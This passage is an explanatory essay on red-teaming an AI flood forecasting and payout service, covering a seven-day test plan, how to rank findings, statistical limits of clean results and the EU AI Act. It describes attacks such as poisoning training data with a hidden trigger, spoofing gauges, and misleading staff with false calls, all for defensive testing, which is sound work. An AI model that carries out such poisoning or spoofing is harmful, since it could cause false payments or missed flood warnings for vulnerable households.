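The team needs people who understand security, statistics, rivers and the valley's communities. A hydrologist might notice that a false flood wave reaches the lower gauges before the upper ones, which would reveal the attack. A herder might know that the survey took place while most herding families were away with their animals. For banks, the European Commission requires a test manager with at least five years' experience and at least two other testers with two years each, but that experience is in security testing. Majumdar and colleagues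 report that most company employees who red-team AI have limited knowledge of social, legal or ethical questions.

Community members should join before the team decides what counts as harm. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) draws on 26 interviews and observation of three public events to examine whose interests red teaming of generative AI protects and who gets to define a problem. In the flood service, an engineer may regard a false payout as the worst failure because it empties the fund, while a widow whose household has never been on the list may think being left out is worse.

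### The seven days

Each test needs a pass mark that the owner and the team agree on before they see any results. Otherwise, the owner may decide that a 4% failure rate is fine, and a team that wants an impressive report may decide that 1% is alarming. The marks for the flood service might look like this.

| Day | Work | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Map the chain from gauge to payment | The owner can name everyone able to change each input |
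| 2 | Test sensors and other inputs, including news if the service reads it | The two bridge gauges can't trigger a payment on 150 random dry days or on the 20 dry days with the highest genuine forecasts below 60% |
| 3 | Test the training data | With 1% of days poisoned, the trigger adds at most 5 points more than it does on a clean model |
| 4 | Test targeting and fairness | No group on the agreed list has an exclusion error more than 10 points above the overall figure |
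| 5 | Test staff | Somebody reports the test message within 10 minutes, and no officer can release money alone |
| 6 | Combine two attacks | At most 1 of 20 rehearsed decisions goes the attacker's way |
| 7 | Report, replay the attacks with staff and clean up | Every finding has a person responsible for it and a date for retesting |

On the first day, the team follows one gauge reading and one household record through the whole system and chooses which attackers to play. Bank tests use at least three scenarios, and only one may involve a speculative threat. The flood team could play the shopkeeper, a contractor with access to the archive, and a local official who wants payments for his supporters.

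On the second day, most of the team works on the gauges and other inputs while one person prepares the poisoned archives. The 20 training runs might take 12 hours, so they should start that evening. On the third morning, the team can test the models and see whether the owner's usual checks find the poison.

On the fourth day, the team mostly runs calculations on a copy of the household list, using the survey completed earlier. Scheduling the fifth day depends on other people's shifts. If each rehearsed decision takes three minutes, an officer can work through 20 past days in an hour, which leaves enough time to include the night shift. The owner should approve the test messages and brief the staff well before then.

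The team should test combined attacks on a separate day because two weak attacks may succeed together. Sinha and colleagues point out that the way a system's parts interact can make it vulnerable even when each part is secure. Suppose the genuine forecast is 45%. Raising the readings from the two bridge gauges brings it to 53%, which isn't enough for a payment. A false call about a release from the dam persuades officers to override a forecast of 45% in only 1 of 20 rehearsals. But when officers see 53% and then hear about the dam, they approve the payment in 7 of 20, because the false readings make the false story more believable. Officers who take part on day five will be suspicious by day six, so the team should hold some officers back until then.

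The team should tell the owner about urgent findings immediately, without waiting for the report. If it discovers on day two that the live gauges still accept the factory password, for example, somebody should also check whether a stranger has already used it. The European Central Bank likewise requires that any fault that puts a bank in imminent danger be shared immediately.

On the last day, the team shows the staff each attack step by step, and the staff explain what they saw at the time. The team may learn that an officer noticed the false reading but didn't know whom to call. Afterward, the team closes its accounts, removes its programs and deletes the poisoned data.

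The report should mark any test the team didn't finish as unfinished. If the training runs crashed on the second night, the owner has learned nothing about poisoning, but a reader could easily mistake an empty row in the results table for a clean result.

### Which finding to repair first

The team should rank its findings by the resources the attack requires, how much harm it does and how often somebody catches it in time. Suppose the week produced these three findings.

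| Finding | Attacker's cost | Harm if it works | Caught in time | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A caller persuades an officer to withdraw a flood warning | One phone call | Families stay in the path of the water | 9 of 20 rehearsals | 1 |
| Two bridge gauges trigger a payment when the forecast is already 52% | An evening and $30 of equipment | The fund loses $100,000 in a dry week | 6 of 20 replays | 2 |
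| A contractor plants a trigger in the archive | Months of inside access | False payments or missed floods until somebody finds the bad records | 1 of 20 trials | 3 |

The team tests the phone call first because it takes little effort and could lead to deaths, even though staff caught it most often. The caller can also try again. If each call has a 45% chance of being caught and the attempts are independent, an attacker who calls twice has an 80% chance of succeeding at least once. A failed call may put the staff on guard, which would lower that chance.

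The poisoned archive is the hardest attack to catch, but few people could carry it out. It would deserve a higher rank if the owner were in a dispute with the contractor over unpaid bills. The counts in the table are too small to settle a close decision. With 9 catches in 20 rehearsals, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 68%.

Many organisations rate each factor from 1 to 5 and multiply the ratings, which can hide a serious finding. An attack that is very cheap (5), deadly (5) and usually caught (1) scores 25, so it ranks below an attack rated 3 on every factor, which scores 27. It is safer to put any finding that could kill people at the top, and use cost and detection to order the rest.

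A team might repair weaknesses in a different order from their ranking. A rule requiring two people to approve the withdrawal of a warning might take a day to introduce, while a secure archive might take months. Some weaknesses can't be fully repaired. Sinha and colleagues note that researchers have studied adversarial inputs to image classifiers for more than a decade with little progress on preventing them, whereas programmers can often fix an ordinary software fault with a small code change. They advise owners to surround a model with other safeguards rather than rely on it being perfectly secure. For the flood service, that could mean a second forecast from a physics-based model and a call to the dam before any payment.

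### What a clean result proves

Suppose an attack succeeds with probability p each time, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no success in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest success rate that is still plausible, the team sets this chance to 5% and solves for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If all 60 attack trials fail, the team can state with 95% confidence that the true success rate is below about 4.9%. At any higher rate, 60 straight failures would happen less than one time in 20. For a large number of trials n, 3/n gives nearly the same bound.

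| Trials with no success | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 14 | 19% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 150 | 2.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

A service that issues a forecast every 12 hours gives the team only 14 live cycles in a week. An attack that fails in all 14 might still work almost one time in five. The wait between live forecasts is also the reason for the estimate that a black-box attack on a weather model would take 500 days. A replica removes this limit for dry days but not for floods. If the archive holds only 20 floods, even a team with fast computers can't show that an attack hides fewer than 14% of floods.

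The owner can also use the formula to choose a pass mark. Suppose the shopkeeper might try five times a year, and the fund could survive one false payment in ten years. That is one success in 50 attempts, or 2%, so the team needs 150 clean trials, the number scheduled for day two.

These figures assume that the trials are independent. If the team ran 60 trials by replaying six storms ten times each, with slightly different false readings, the results within each storm would probably be similar. In the worst case, the 60 trials would provide only as much information as six independent ones, and the highest plausible success rate would be 39%. A ten-year archive lets the team choose 150 dry days about 24 days apart, which would be much closer to independent than 150 days from one dry season.

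#### Why the 5% doesn't apply to an attacker who adapts

The calculation covers only attacks drawn at random in the same way as the trials, but a real attacker chooses his day. The shopkeeper's two gauges trigger a payment only if the genuine forecast is at least 52%. Suppose one dry day in a hundred meets that threshold. A team that tests 60 random dry days has a 55% chance of missing every such day and reporting no successes. The shopkeeper can read the published forecast, wait for one of the three or four such days a year, and succeed every time he tries.

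Knowing that the attack works on fewer than 5% of dry days would not protect the owner, so the pass mark for day two also includes the 20 dry days with the highest genuine forecasts. In every test, the team should search for the worst case and report those results separately from the random trials.

No simple formula gives the number of weaknesses a search missed, because that depends on the searchers' skill. The owner can measure that skill roughly by planting known faults. Suppose a trusted employee hides ten weaknesses in the replica before the test, and the team finds seven of them along with 14 real ones. If real weaknesses are as easy to find as planted ones, the team has found about 70% of the real ones, so there are about 20 in total and six remain undiscovered. With only ten planted faults, though, the team's true rate could be as low as 35%, which would leave 26 undiscovered. Real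 weaknesses may also be harder to find than the ones an employee thinks of.

A clean result also applies only to the version of the model, the set of gauges and the staff that the team tested. If the service retrains its model a month later, the result may no longer hold.

### Is AI red teaming well enough defined to rely on?

A result is hard to interpret if two teams can mean different things by the same test. Majumdar and colleagues report that people who red-team AI don't agree on what such a test should cover, how to organise it or how to judge the results. They warn that the exercise could become a performance that makes an organisation look careful without reducing any danger. They also say most teams focus too much on faults in the model and neglect the software, people and institutions around it. Many AI experts, for example, don't consider insiders.

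Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to start before anyone builds a model, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all. A one-week test of a finished service comes too late to ask that question. The team can show that households game the poverty ranking, but the owner has already spent money on it and may not want to hear that a village meeting could have chosen the recipients.

Sinha and colleagues, mostly security and AI researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, would address the vagueness by treating AI red teaming as a branch of cyber red teaming. AI teams could adopt cyber teams' rules of engagement, methods for describing attackers and procedures for disclosing faults, and security teams could learn to attack models.

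Other researchers think AI is too different for methods from cybersecurity, which they worry would impose the wrong structure while the technology is changing quickly. They want separate centres for reporting AI faults and separate rules for rewarding people who find them. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers ignore the distinction between AI and cybersecurity.

For forecasting systems, the evidence favours combining the two, because the attacks range from blocked rain gauges to calculated changes in a model's input. But cybersecurity tests mainly look for harm to the organisation that owns the system, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge. If the flood service wrongly excludes rural widows, the organisation may lose nothing. A team that used only the methods of a bank test could miss that harm, so the flood service's schedule gives targeting and fairness a full day.

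### Who pays, who reads the report and who checks the repairs

Banks choose and pay their own testers, which gives the testers a reason to please them. To limit this, the authority's test manager can object before the bank signs the contract. The European Central Bank also requires the large banks it supervises to use outside testers. Other financial firms may sometimes use their own staff, but at least every third test must involve outside testers.

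For the flood service, a donor could take the authority's role by approving the team and receiving its report directly. The team's fee should be the same whatever it finds, because being paid more for each finding would give it a reason to exaggerate. It would also have a reason to understate problems if it hoped for another contract from the owner.

The donor may not be neutral either, especially if it has praised the service in public. An owner that fears losing its funding over a bad result will also try to keep the weakest parts out of the test. For tests of banks, the European Commission encourages authorities to ensure that the people who manage a test don't also supervise the bank during the test. A donor could similarly keep the staff who manage the test apart from those who decide on next year's grant.

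Bank tests stay confidential, since a list of unrepaired faults would help attackers. The flood service has a stronger reason to publish, because the households that depend on it can't move to a competitor. It could publish the scope, pass marks and results soon after the test, and hold back the details of each attack until it has repaired the faults. If a fault lies in a published model that other services also use, the team should warn the model's developers and those services first. Sinha and colleagues expect that disclosure may take longer and involve more organisations when a fault can't be fully repaired.

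A bank's repair plan must give the cause of each fault, who is responsible for fixing it, the expected completion date and the risk of not fixing it. The team then checks that the repair works. Suppose the false phone call originally succeeded in 30% of rehearsals. If nothing had changed, the call would fail nine times in a row only 4% of the time, so nine clean rehearsals are reasonable evidence that the new rule has helped. Showing that the success rate is now below 5% would take 60 clean rehearsals.

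The repair can also cause new problems. A stricter limit on gauge readings might stop the shopkeeper but also reject the first genuine sign of a flash flood, so the team should repeat the ordinary accuracy tests. Majumdar and colleagues think this kind of follow-up separates useful red teaming from red teaming done for show. Three years between tests would be too long for a flood model that is retrained on new data every year. The owner could rerun the automatic tests after each retraining and bring back the outside team after a major change, such as a new data supplier or a different action threshold.

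### What EU law asks of such a system

The EU's AI Act will make resistance to some of these attacks a legal duty for high-risk systems. *Article 15* requires such systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, they must also have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that use poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components or adversarial inputs, as well as attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model.

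The article requires no red-team test and sets no pass mark. It requires developers to declare a system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but not how often attacks succeed. It is also unclear which attackers the article covers. The shopkeeper is clearly an unauthorised third party, but a contractor with permission to edit the archive may not be, and an owner who deceives a fairness auditor probably isn't. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions and notes that researchers have paid them little attention.

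If a public authority in the EU ran the invented flood service, the service's poverty ranking would probably count as high-risk under the AI Act. The European Commission gives the example of a system that assesses and prioritises applications for income support when money is limited. The flood forecast is harder to classify. The Act's emergency dispatch category excludes general disaster forecasting but includes a system that predicts a wildfire and also triggers the dispatch of firefighters. A flood model that releases cash is somewhere between the two, and another category might still cover it.

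These duties don't apply yet. A European Union amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as deciding who receives public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system already in use before the relevant date is generally exempt unless its design changes significantly. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

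One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and are still developing the others. NVIDIA, which has its own AI red team, describes red teaming as a way for organisations to explore immediate risks until standards and mature tests exist. For now, the flood service and its testers would have to set their own pass marks.
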